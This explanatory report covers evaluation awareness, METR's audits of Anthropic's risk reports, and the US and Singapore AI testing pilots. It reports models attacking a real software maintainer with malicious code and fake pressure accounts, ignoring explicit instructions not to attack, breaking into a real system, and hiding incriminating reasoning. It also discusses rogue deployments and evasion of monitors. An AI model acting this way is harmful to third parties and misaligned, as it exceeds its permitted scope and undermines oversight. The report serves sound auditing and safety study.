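By 2026 the question of awareness also affected how researchers interpreted real misbehaviour. On 28 July the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) noticed unusual data transfers during a test of models' hacking abilities, according to AISI's *Incident Report*. The models had access to the open internet, and some had acted against people outside the test. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took such unsanctioned actions in nine of 43 runs. In the worst run, it submitted malicious code to a stranger's software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. AISI (2026) reports that the attack caused no real-world harm.

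In October the institute published a simulated replay of the incident. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) added up to 16 clarifications to the model's summary of its own progress, for instance that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test. With all 16, Mythos 5 continued the attack in every sample. Yet when the researchers asked it directly, it usually answered that an attack would harm a real person. Even after they added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it attacked in 3 of 25 samples.

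The institute also tested eight models in 100 new simulated hacking exercises, each with a specified target. It recorded how often the models tried to deliver malicious code to anyone other than the specified target.

| Model | Runs | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason when it did not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 200 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 500 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
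| Claude Opus 5 | 500 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 300 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 300 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 500 | 0% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 500 | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-6 Astra | 300 | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |

Anthropic's models attacked far less after Mythos 5, while OpenAI's attacked more with each new model. GPT-5.5's zero attack rate is less reassuring than Opus 5.5's, because GPT-5.5 mostly held back when an attack looked impractical and might attack if the obstacles were smaller. Opus 4.8 ran out of room in 153 of its 200 runs, so its 8% attack rate may be too low.

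The newer Anthropic models were also much more likely to suspect that their alignment was being tested. Mythos 5 raised this possibility in only 2% of runs. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore can't say whether the later models are better behaved or just better at recognising this sort of test, although the difference between 60% and 1% is much too large to be chance.

Suspecting that its surroundings are fake can also make a model behave worse. When the researchers asked Mythos 5 whether the maintainer was real, it often argued that the maintainer was part of the exercise. In 90% of its answers, it cited a file in the maintainer's project that contained instructions for AI coding assistants, although many real programmers keep such a file. Thinking about a test made o3 more honest, but Mythos 5 used the idea of a simulation to justify attacking a real person. Evaluation awareness can therefore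 make a model look either safer or more dangerous than it would be in ordinary use.

GPT-6 Astra's attacks are the hardest to interpret. In 89% of runs, its reasoning correctly described its tool results as fabricated, so it may have attacked only because it thought nobody could get hurt. Järviniemi and colleagues still recommend taking such attacks seriously, because models can wrongly believe that a real situation is fake. They cite an OpenAI finding that in 0.76% of the company's internal traffic, where the work was real, a model's reasoning showed signs of believing it was in a simulation.

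OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes Astra as better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol. In a simulation based on more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags as Sol for serious misaligned behaviour. In the institute's test, however, it attacked more than four times as often as Sol. Both results could be right, since ordinary coding work provides less incentive to misbehave than a hacking exercise. But OpenAI also found that Astra is less likely to put incriminating information in its chain of thought, so stated awareness is a less reliable measure for Astra than it was for o3.

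Apollo also tested Astra before its release. According to the news site Transformer, Apollo concluded that because Astra was so often aware that it was being evaluated, low rates of misbehaviour "do not provide substantial evidence about the model's alignment or misalignment".

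## METR reviews Anthropic's risk reports

A model may recognise that it is being tested, so developers also use other evidence to argue that it is safe, such as how they trained it, what it can't yet do and how closely they monitor it. Anthropic makes this argument in risk reports, which explain how dangerous it thinks its models are and why. METR has reviewed these reports as an outside auditor since October 2025. It has agreed every time that the risk of catastrophe was low, but often thought that Anthropic's evidence did not show this.

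### Judging an argument instead of a model

METR also tests models itself. Before Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5 in June 2026, METR (2026) ran it on 38 of its hardest software tasks. Mythos 5 solved some that no public model METR had tested could solve, and the tasks did not show the limits of its abilities. METR concluded that the model probably couldn't fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks. It added that a more confident answer would take more time, more tests and more information from Anthropic.

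In a review, by contrast, Anthropic writes the argument and METR judges it. METR splits the argument into claims. For each one, it checks whether the evidence is clear and complete, whether the reasoning holds, and whether METR itself believes the claim, which it may do for reasons Anthropic didn't give.

A review can cover things that test prompts can't reveal, such as how a company trains its models or who monitors them while they work. But the company chooses which claims to make and supplies most of the evidence, so a reviewer may never learn of a problem that the company left out or failed to notice.

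| Published | Subject | What METR could see | Is the risk low? | Is the argument good enough? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 | Full report, internal files, staff interviews | Yes | Mostly |
| March 2026 | Sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 | Full report, written questions and answers | Yes | Yes, with significant gaps |
| May 2026 | Automated research | Report and some non-public material | Yes | No |
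| October 2026 | Misalignment | Internal version of the report only | Yes, as a best guess | No |
| November 2026 | Automated research | Full report and eleven weeks inside the company | Yes | A warning threshold had plausibly been crossed |

### The 2025 pilot

*Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) argued that there was a very low but not quite negligible risk of Anthropic's models acting on their own in ways that contribute to a catastrophe. It considered nine ways this could happen, such as a model sabotaging safety research or hiding flaws in code for later models to exploit. The argument relied on three general claims: Opus 4 was unreliable on complex tasks, couldn't reliably hide what it had done, and was unlikely to have stable dangerous goals.

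METR read the unredacted report, a draft of Anthropic's internal review and sample data from earlier alignment tests. It interviewed key employees and sent Anthropic a checklist of assumptions that METR's judgment would depend on. It also asked whether any employee had blown the whistle about the report. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) reproduces the checklist without Anthropic's answers, which METR could not publish.

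METR agreed that the risk was low. It objected mainly to the claim about covering tracks, because Opus 4 might act on a bad motive without first writing it in its reasoning, and people monitoring that reasoning would then miss the motive. METR thought this unlikely, given the model's limited abilities.

An earlier draft of METR's review listed 6 significant issues and 17 minor ones, while the published version listed 3 and 9. Anthropic had corrected some of the problems in its report and answered other objections privately. At METR's suggestion, Anthropic also disclosed, without publishing the number, that it had given METR an estimate of how much more computing went into Opus 4 than into earlier models. The report improved under review, but METR dropped some objections because of explanations that outsiders can't check.

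### Opus 4.6 and an incident nobody had found

METR reviewed two versions of the report on Opus 4.6, one dated 11 February 2026 and a revision it received on 3 March. METR (2026) published both reviews and expected Anthropic to update the public report to match the revision. Anthropic had removed five passages from the public version. METR read all five and found the removals reasonable, though it thought Anthropic could have released some of the information in one of them with little downside.

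In its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report*, METR again agreed that the risk was very low but not negligible. It had two major disagreements with Anthropic's argument. First, evaluation awareness might have weakened Anthropic's alignment tests, which had also missed some minor misbehaviour. Second, Anthropic had little evidence of what Opus 4.6 could not do, and relied mainly on a small survey of its own staff. METR was "uncertain" about the claim that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to be able to hide bad goals from the tests.

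Anthropic answered more than two dozen of METR's questions, and some of the answers changed the review. One question was about SHADE-Arena, which tests whether a model can carry out a suspicious side task without attracting attention. Anthropic said privately that its experiments with the test had methodological problems and that Opus 4.6 was probably worse at this than reported. METR became slightly less worried about the model and slightly more worried that other experiments in the report had undetected errors. METR also withdrew an objection after Anthropic explained why the model had become more willing to help with safety research, but the review does not include that explanation.

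METR said it was more confident because Opus 4.6 had already been in public use for weeks without a major incident. In September, however, Anthropic disclosed that an early version of Opus 4.6 had broken into a real organisation's system in January. The model had been told it was in a simulation, but the hacking test it was taking had been connected to the internet by mistake.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes how the case was discovered. The company had searched about 141,000 transcripts for such incidents and found three, but the search had missed a set of transcripts from tests with internet access. Staff noticed the set in August while gathering transcripts to share with METR. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no further cases of similar severity.

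METR's statement about public use was still accurate, because the break-in happened in a test. But "no known incidents" is weak evidence if the developer hasn't looked thoroughly. The episode also suggests that an audit can be useful before the auditor writes anything, because the company rechecks its own records to prepare for it.

### A staff survey that could not support the conclusion

In a broader risk report, also dated February 2026, Anthropic argued that there was a very low risk of Opus 4.6 or a less capable model causing a catastrophe by automating research and development. It relied on a survey of how its employees used the model. In May, METR judged that this section of the report did not adequately support its conclusion.

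METR objected to the size of the survey, the way it framed its questions and the coarse choice of answers. METR's earlier research had also shown that people find it hard to give well-calibrated answers to questions like these. To see why size matters, suppose a company asks 20 researchers whether a model could replace a colleague, and all 20 say no. Even if they are a random sample, the same reasoning that applied to the failed jailbreaks shows that as many as 14% of the company's researchers could believe the model is capable of it.

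Anthropic had also counted one missing response as a negative one. A single response could matter because the survey was small and meant to catch early signs of a dangerous ability, which might first appear in one person's answer.

METR's broader objection was that Anthropic had considered only full automation. A model could also be dangerous if it greatly sped up AI research while people still did part of the work. The November assessment later covered this possibility.

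METR wrote that, on Anthropic's evidence alone, it would likely have disagreed that the risk was very low. It agreed because of other evidence, including its own tests of Opus 4.6 and the absence of public reports that the model had automated any key field. METR was right to consider this other evidence, because a conclusion can be true even when the argument for it is bad.

Anthropic then proposed revisions, which METR also reviewed. The updated version of METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* still concludes that the section does not adequately support its conclusion. METR published both reviews and recommended that readers use the original. This practice is useful because a reader who saw only a corrected report and a milder review would not know what the company had first been willing to publish.

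### Low risk without proof that the safeguards work

In August 2026 Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk that misalignment leads to catastrophe from "very low" to "low", according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) makes separate claims about the models' abilities, their goals and the company's safeguards. Anthropic argues that its models are unlikely to be good at acting covertly. It is more hesitant about its safeguards in the worst case, a model with hidden bad goals in every situation, and claims only that catastrophic harm from such a model is "somewhat likely to be mitigated".

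METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) examines this argument. The reviewers worked only from the internal version of the report and describe their review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic had the right to block the review or remove any part of it, but removed nothing. METR made small changes after hearing Anthropic's comments but kept its conclusions.

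The METR reviewers' best guess was that the risk was indeed low, mainly because the models' abilities were limited. They gave much less credit to the safeguards and the alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

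"The risk is low" and "the control works" are therefore separate claims, and the October review supports the first much more than the second. Some invented numbers show how far apart they can be. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model would attempt something catastrophic, a 1% chance that it would be able to carry it out, and a 50% chance that the safeguards would fail to stop it. If these chances are independent, the risk is

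0.10 × 0.01 × 0.50 = 0.0005

or 0.05%. Without any safeguards it would be 0.1%, which is still low. Now suppose that the next model has a 50% chance of being able to do it, and nothing else changes:

0.10 × 0.50 × 0.50 = 0.025

The risk is now 2.5%, fifty times as high as before, although the safeguards are just as good. A company that had taken the first result as proof that its safeguards worked would have had no warning of this increase.

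Limited ability is a good reason to think that today's models are safe, and it protects people no less than a filter does. But this reason will stop holding as models become more capable. It also depends on measuring what models can do, and METR's test of Mythos 5 had already failed to find the upper limit of its abilities.

### Eleven weeks inside the company

For its next assessment, METR studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR staff, the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people, worked at the company from 12 August to 29 October. They held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing, staffing and AI use.

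METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not have been surprised if the figure were 1.3 or 3 times. On the main measure, Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks into one score, progress since October 2025 had been 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other versions of the analysis gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gave 1.4.

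METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the speed-up. This figure is much less certain than the others because METR could not compare Anthropic with an otherwise identical company that does its research without AI.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) came out on the same day. METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low, but thought it plausible that these models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automated research.

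The private version of the August report was less definite than the public one about how much AI had sped up Anthropic's research. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that in the public version, Anthropic acknowledged a considerable speedup but put it below a factor of two. In the private version, its central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but found it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private indicators.

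Nobody can measure research speed precisely enough to tell 1.97 from 2, so the public wording was technically defensible but gave readers the wrong impression. Only someone who had read both versions could have pointed this out, which is a strong argument for giving auditors access to private material.

Five days after METR published, Anthropic said in an amended securities filing that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated research. It based this on what it expected from future models and on its overall rate of progress, rather than on what it had observed from current models.

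### When the auditor builds the case

A reviewer of a company's risk report has to work with the argument the company chose. METR avoided this constraint in its Frontier Risk Report of May 2026. For that report, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each let METR use their most capable internal models and see the models' unedited chains of thought. They also gave METR non-public information about what the models could do and how staff used and monitored them.

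METR chose its own question, which was whether AI agents inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. It sorted the evidence into means, motive and opportunity. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* concludes that agents at the time plausibly had all three for a small rogue deployment, but lacked the means to make one that would be very hard to shut down. METR expected this to change substantially within months.

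This conclusion is more informative than a verdict on someone else's argument because it specifies what the models could probably do as well as what they couldn't. It also applies to companies that had published no comparable report for METR to review. According to METR, its staff have also attacked some companies' internal monitoring systems directly and found new weaknesses.

The companies could not veto the final report, but any of the four could have left the project before approving the use of its information, with no public explanation. METR also writes that it sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant, and that it tried not to invite comparisons between companies. Such comparisons would help a buyer or regulator who wants to know which company is safest.

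### How thorough an audit is

In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage and colleagues proposed a way to describe such differences. Their AI Assurance Levels run from AAL-1, for audits of a system over a limited time, to AAL-4, for continuous checks that would remain reliable even if the company tried to deceive the auditor. With a stated level, readers would know how much trust an audit requires, which they can't tell from the word "independent".

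METR's reviews of the risk reports seem to belong near the bottom of this scale. METR acknowledged after the 2025 pilot that its practices would not withstand a developer who tried to game the review. Auditors who work inside the company are harder to deceive, because they may come across documents or conversations that nobody planned to show them. But a company determined to hide something could probably still keep it from a few visiting auditors.

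Anthropic announced the new arrangement in October. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) describes the access as "employee-like" and states that evaluators should hold no equity in the company they evaluate. The Ukrainian news report *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026) adds that six METR researchers have company laptops, office space and access to internal tools. Anthropic gave up the right to block publication and limited redactions to narrow categories fixed in advance, such as customer data and model architecture. METR may comment publicly on whether a redaction was justified.

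### Who controls access, publication and money

METR took no payment from Anthropic for the November assessment, though it accepted free tokens (the units in which AI companies charge for the use of their models). It also raised commitments of about $71 million from other sources in six months. It is therefore less dependent on Anthropic than an auditor is on a client that pays it.

METR still depends on the companies for access, and it says it needs good working relationships with them. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that it is not, because it has too few staff and Anthropic can revoke any authority it has. The essay also quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges argues that an accountant with similar ties would probably have to withdraw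 from an audit.

The point about authority seems right. METR can't demand a document, delay a release or fine anyone. The point about social ties is harder to assess. METR has published several findings that embarrassed Anthropic, which a captured auditor would be unlikely to do, and Anthropic let the October review appear when it could have blocked it. But METR has never disagreed with Anthropic's conclusion that the risk was low, though any honest auditor would have agreed if the risk really was low. Nobody has yet seen what would happen if METR concluded that a model was too dangerous to keep using.

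Redaction is now the more pressing problem. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence the auditors had found most informative. For this assessment, Anthropic could redact any non-public information, not just the narrow categories it had announced in October. METR was free to share its main conclusions about risk, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

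Anthropic's reason for the redactions is that the information could help other developers move faster. A British parliamentary committee asked about the redactions on 27 November. In reply, White (2026), Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, refused to give the committee the unredacted report or the missing information, and accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work".

If rapid automated research is dangerous, publishing instructions for it would increase the danger, so the reason for the redactions is better than it may sound. But the same information is worth a great deal of money to Anthropic, and outsiders can't tell whether it made any particular redaction for safety or commercial reasons.

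Anthropic could let a second auditor or a government institute read the redacted evidence in confidence and publish its own conclusion. This would be especially useful because METR says that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations, so another team might read it differently.

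## Government pilots in the United States and Singapore

Auditors like METR will never test most AI applications, but a government can arrange outside tests for them. The United States and Singapore have both tried this in small pilots. In the American pilot, a government agency set the tasks, organised the testing and calculated the scores. In Singapore, a government-backed foundation introduced companies to testing firms and did not ask to see the results. Both kinds of test can find faults, but neither pilot compared an application with and without its safeguards, so neither could show that a safeguard had helped.

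### A spoiler rule in place of a dangerous secret

The American pilot was part of Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA), a programme of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US government's measurement agency. Five organisations submitted seven applications, according to Amironesei, Godil and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)*. Each application attempted at least one of three tasks:

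- TV Spoilers: discuss a television series without giving away the plot.
- Meal Planner: suggest food that fits a person's diet and allergies.
- Pathfinder: help plan a trip without inventing facts.

NIST's pilot tests use harmless stand-ins for more serious tasks. NIST won't run tests with real people's private data, for example, but it can test whether a chatbot withholds information about fictional characters. Schwartz, Fiscus and colleagues (2024) explain in *The NIST Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA) Pilot Evaluation Plan* that the plot of a series stands for private data, intellectual property or dangerous materials.

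Applications went through three kinds of test. In model testing, an engineer typically ran a short script of prompts. In red teaming, 51 people across the pilot tried to make the applications fail. In field testing, 19 people used them as ordinary users would. Under the plan, testers would not be told which application they had.

For TV Spoilers, one scripted prompt was a request for the plot of *Friends* without spoilers beyond a certain episode of the fourth season. Red teamers tried to extract twists and endings, while field testers asked about series they might want to watch. NIST (2025) counted both giving away a spoiler and withholding harmless information, such as which other shows the actors had been in, as guardrail violations. This definition is sensible because an application can't pass by refusing everything.

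Using spoilers also removes the need for secrecy. NIST could publish its prompts and its instructions to red teamers, whereas participants in Anthropic's bounty programme need permission to reveal even the questions. Graders don't need to know chemistry to recognise a leaked ending.

How often an application leaks spoilers is weak evidence of how well it would guard a dangerous secret. Developers work much harder to stop a model explaining nerve gas than to protect the ending of a sitcom, and attackers would work much harder to get the nerve gas information. The rule against spoilers can also be vague. Another scripted prompt, about Chandler's love interests in *Friends*, is hard to answer without giving away some of the plot.

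The ARIA pilot is better understood as a trial of evaluation methods. ARIA is not a certification programme, according to GovCIO Media & Research's *NIST Launches ARIA to Redefine How AI Is Evaluated*.

### How the answers become one score

Two groups of people judged the applications, without automatic graders. Seven annotators read the conversations and answered set questions, such as whether the application had violated a guardrail. The red teamers and field testers filled in questionnaires about their own sessions.

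*Branching Out* (Greenberg, Hall and colleagues, 2025) describes how NIST combined the answers. NIST converted them to a scale from 0 to 10, where higher means riskier, and arranged them in a measurement tree. The individual answers are at the bottom, and each level summarises the one below using a rule the designers choose, such as the mean, median or maximum. Anyone who doubts the top score can trace it back to the individual answers.

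For example, these are the field testers' scores for the TV Spoilers application on five questions:

| Was the application... | Score |
|---|---|
| unhelpful? | 5.00 |
| inaccurate? | 1.67 |
| incomplete? | 5.00 |
| dissatisfying? | 5.00 |
| revealing spoilers? | 0.00 |

The median of the five is 5.00. The annotators' scores for the same set of conversations, on seven questions of their own, had a mean of 3.58. The field-testing score is the mean of the two:

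(5.00 + 3.58) ÷ 2 = 4.29

Red teaming scored 3.55 and the scripted prompts scored 2.29. The overall score is the highest of the three, so it is 4.29.

The arithmetic is easy to follow, which makes it easy to spot a problem. Only one of the users' five questions was about spoilers, and the answer to it made no difference. With the other four scores at 1.67, 5.00, 5.00 and 5.00, the median is 5.00 whether the users saw no spoilers at all or were certain that they had. Half of the field-testing score for an application with a spoiler guardrail therefore reflects how useful people found it. (NIST calls the overall score a measure of validity and reliability, so it does not claim to measure the guardrail alone.)

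The overall score also depended on NIST's use of the median. The median of the users' five scores was 5.00, but the mean was 3.33. If NIST had used the mean, field testing would have scored 3.46, red teaming would have been the highest of the three, and the overall score would have been 3.55. NIST plans to explore giving some questions more weight than others, which would help if it gave the most weight to the questions about the guardrail.

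### Where the judgements disagreed

NIST published example scores for three of the applications, which it calls A, B and C. Each did a different task, so the rows of this table can't be compared with one another.

| Application | Scripted prompts: annotators | Red teaming: annotators | Red teaming: testers | Field testing: annotators | Field testing: users | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
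| A, Pathfinder | 0.72 | 3.52 | 2.24 | 3.06 | 1.67 | 2.88 |
| B, TV Spoilers | 2.29 | 3.75 | 3.34 | 3.58 | 5.00 | 4.29 |
| C, Meal Planner | 6.30 | 3.74 | 3.05 | 3.56 | 2.03 | 6.30 |

In five of the six comparisons, the annotators gave worse scores than the people who had used the application, partly because the two groups answered different questions. But in the TV Spoilers field test, both groups answered questions about the guardrail. The users' score for having seen spoilers was 0.00, while the annotators' score for guardrail violations was 3.26.

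There are at least three possible reasons. Users who have never seen a series may not realise that a casual remark gives away the ending. The annotators also counted cases where the application withheld harmless information, which users were not asked about. And the users' figure appears to be a median, which would be zero even if a large minority had seen spoilers. Separate scores for leaks and needless refusals would help show which reason matters most.

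The Meal Planner application did worst on the scripted prompts and much better with real people. Greenberg and colleagues suggest that users may have missed problems that annotators spotted, that the model may struggle with single scripted prompts, or that the script may not resemble real use. The last explanation seems quite likely, because all eight scripted prompts were about hamburgers and hot dogs for the Fourth of July, and one asked for them "the more raw, the better".

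The overall score is the maximum of the three levels, so these few prompts determined it. The mean would have been 4.16 instead of 6.30. Taking the maximum is cautious because an average can hide a serious failure in one kind of test, but it also means the result can depend entirely on the smallest and noisiest sample.

The annotators gave 741 verdicts on whether an application had violated a guardrail, and in 111 of them (15%) they could not tell. They found a violation in 29% of the remaining 630 verdicts, but in only 18% of a set of 267 verdicts that NIST labels "calibrated". Calibration usually means that graders agree on a common standard. If the two sets cover similar conversations, many of the apparent violations depended on how strictly each annotator read the rules.

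For superfluous information, the three applications scored 7.41, 7.42 and 7.42 in field testing, and 4.69 each in red teaming. Such close matches are hard to explain, because the applications do different tasks and the whole category has only 65 annotations. NIST may have filled gaps with a shared average, in which case these scores don't show how any particular application performed.

Greenberg and colleagues decline to rank the models because the trees do not yet show how uncertain each score is. That is clearly right with 19 field testers, when NIST had said the full programme would have thousands. In September 2026 NIST listed a new publication, the *ARIA Evaluation Planning Manual*, which outlines the components of an ARIA-style evaluation. Its abstract describes it as a guide to planning such tests, so it adds more to the method than to the pilot's findings.

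### Singapore pairs companies with testing firms

The AI Verify Foundation, a non-profit subsidiary of Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority, launched the Global AI Assurance Pilot in February 2025. The foundation matched 17 organisations that had AI applications with 16 specialist testing firms. The participants came from Singapore and eight other places, and the applications covered ten industries, including banking and healthcare. Sixteen of the 17 applications were already live, although seven of those were in beta or open only to selected users.

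Five of the 17 organisations called "deployers" in the pilot were vendors whose clients would use the product. Each of the 17 decided which risks mattered most to it, and the tests covered some of those risks. The most common worry was inaccurate or incomplete output.

The Foundation says that 14 testers used automatic graders and that human reviewers took part in 13 cases, but its table gives these totals as 13 and 14 respectively. Most of the testers who used automatic graders checked them extensively against human judgments, a sensible precaution because such graders can make mistakes.

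An application at Changi General Hospital summarised medical reports and recommended follow-up monitoring for each patient. The main risk was that it would extract a fact wrongly or recommend the wrong follow-up. The testing firm, SoftServe, used the hospital's historical records, and a medical expert set the correct answers. The initial measure was a language model's score for the quality of the summary. Such a score can mislead if it weights every fact equally. Suppose a summary of a colonoscopy gets 19 of 20 facts right but the number of polyps wrong. It would score 95%, and the patient might wait years too long for the next examination.

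SoftServe therefore added two tests that used ordinary program code. One compared the key facts the model had extracted with the expert's version. The other ran those facts through the medical guideline's decision tree to see what the application should have recommended. If the facts were right but the recommendation was wrong, the developers would know where to look for the error.

PRISM Eval and Guardrails AI tested AskMax, Changi Airport's chatbot. PRISM Eval made thousands of adversarial attempts to see how it responded in six areas of content safety. Guardrails AI invented different kinds of traveller and used a language model to generate large numbers of realistic questions they might ask. Guardrails AI then checked the chatbot's responses for made-up answers, toxic content and needless refusals.

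Checking for needless refusals was useful, but the measure used was the share of refused requests that the chatbot should have answered, which doesn't show how often it refuses legitimate questions. Suppose one chatbot gets 10,000 legitimate questions, wrongly refuses 50 of them, and rightly refuses 50 improper ones. Half of its refusals are wrong. A second chatbot wrongly refuses 500 of 10,000 legitimate questions and rightly refuses 4,500 improper ones. Only 10% of its refusals are wrong, but it refuses ten times as many legitimate questions. The airport would also need to know what share of legitimate questions its chatbot refused.

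Little is known about what the hospital and the airport changed afterwards. The Foundation "sought no access to the actual results", so its report describes how the firms tested and what they learned about testing, but gives no scores. Leaving the results private probably made it easier to recruit companies, some of which took part anonymously. But each deployer chose which risks to test, sometimes chose the tester, and kept the results, so an outsider can't tell whether any of the 17 applications did well.

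The tests were also fairly small. Many took 50 to 100 hours of work in total, and most testers used a few hundred test cases, too few to rule out failures rarer than about one in 100. In a guest essay in the report, a co-founder of Guardrails AI argues that about 10,000 prompts are needed to catch a failure rate of 0.01% with 99.99% confidence. That figure is far too low. With 10,000 prompts, the chance of seeing at least one such failure is only 63%:

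1 − 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63

A tester would need about 92,000 cases to reach 99.99%. Two of the pilot's testers ran tens or hundreds of thousands of cases, but an organisation that relied on the essay would stop testing much too early.

One of the pilot's aims was to lay the foundations for a market in AI testing, and many of its lessons came from firms that sell such tests. Their advice may still be good, and much of it is about how difficult testing is. For instance, 13 of the 17 pairs had trouble finding suitable test data. The Foundation planned to continue the pairings in another form, such as an "assurance clinic", and the first members of the next group had joined by the time it published its report. If the next round collected scores, even anonymous ones, outsiders could at least learn how often such applications fail.

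### Neither pilot switched a safeguard off

Besides finding faults, ARIA aimed to learn whether measures to reduce risk "achieve their intended goals" (Schwartz, Waters and colleagues, 2024, *The Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA) Program Evaluation Design Document*). Testing this requires a comparison like the one in the Turkish school, where some pupils had a chatbot without guardrails. The pilot's plan uses the term "control condition" for its scripted prompts, not for a system without the risk-reducing measures.

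Under red teaming, the TV Spoilers application scored 5.40 for guardrail violations. Whether the guardrail was useful depends on how the same application would have scored without it. A score of 9 would mean the guardrail was useful, while 5.5 would mean it did almost nothing and the model probably withheld spoilers because the user had asked it to. Users typically reported no spoilers but gave the application middling marks for helpfulness and completeness. An overcautious guardrail would produce those answers, but a dull chatbot with no guardrail could produce them too.

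*Draft NIST Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA) Pilot Evaluation Plan* (Schwartz, Fiscus and colleagues, 2024) allowed each team one application per task, so a team could not have entered versions with and without the guardrail for comparison. Schwartz and colleagues expected that later rounds might allow more. ARIA would be a good place to try this comparison, because if testers don't know which application they have, they also won't know whether its guardrail is on.

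Singapore's pilot had the same gap. The testing firm AIDX used a points scale to judge how well Synapxe's health assistant blocked requests its policy did not allow. But the underlying model might have refused most of those requests without Synapxe's safeguards.

Running the same requests through the model alone would have answered this, and it could have been done without putting any real user at risk. At least two deployers in the pilot gave their tester access to a staging environment, a private copy of a system used for trials. Another guest essay in the Foundation's report, by a co-founder of the testing firm Advai, recommends comparing versions side by side to see what improves them.

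An organisation needs this comparison if it is deciding whether to pay for a filter, or whether to remove one that annoys its customers. It may not need the comparison if it only wants to know whether its chatbot is fit to use, since a serious fault is a reason to delay the launch whatever caused it.

### A red-teaming report that never appeared

In October 2024, about 40 researchers spent two days attacking AI systems at a security conference in Arlington, Virginia. This was a separate exercise within the ARIA programme, which NIST ran with the company Humane Intelligence. The targets included Meta's Llama model and a system for making video avatars. The researchers found 139 new ways around the systems' safeguards, but NIST never published the completed report, according to The Decoder's *Political pressure reportedly kept a major AI vulnerability study under wraps*.

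The Decoder's account relies on reporting by WIRED. Several people familiar with the matter told WIRED that the report was held back to avoid a conflict with the incoming Trump administration. A former NIST employee said publishing such work had already been "very difficult" under President Biden. NIST and the Department of Commerce declined to comment, so the reason remains an allegation by unnamed sources.

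The figure of 139 is hard to interpret without the report. It works out at one or two discoveries per person per day, but a discovery could be anything from a rude remark to serious help with a crime. The news account does not give the number of failed attempts or how many of the 139 discoveries the companies later fixed. Company representatives attended the event, so the developers may well have learned about their systems' weaknesses, but a hospital or school considering buying one of the systems would not have.

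NIST also lost a chance to improve its guidance. The exercise used the agency's list of AI risks, and some of the list's categories were reportedly too vague to be useful. Other testers who use the list would have benefited from knowing which ones.

The ARIA pilot's report did come out, in November 2025, under the new administration. The pilot's draft plan of June 2024 had promised a public report that would name the participants, and had barred them from advertising their involvement or making claims about performance. A public promise made before anyone knows the results is harder to drop quietly. But the pilot's results, which included scores for spoilers and hamburgers, were also much less likely to embarrass anyone than 139 ways to get past the safeguards of named products.

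The American government has since become more secretive about how it tests AI. On 3 August 2026 the White House announced that it had finalised a voluntary framework for evaluating advanced models. Wang (2026), in *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*, reported that the White House had not disclosed the framework document, the measures it would use or when companies would start using the framework. The nonprofit Protect Democracy Project sued for the records under the Freedom of Information Act and reached an agreement with the administration in September. The administration then declined to produce key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. If a company announces that its model did well under this framework, outsiders will not know what the test was.
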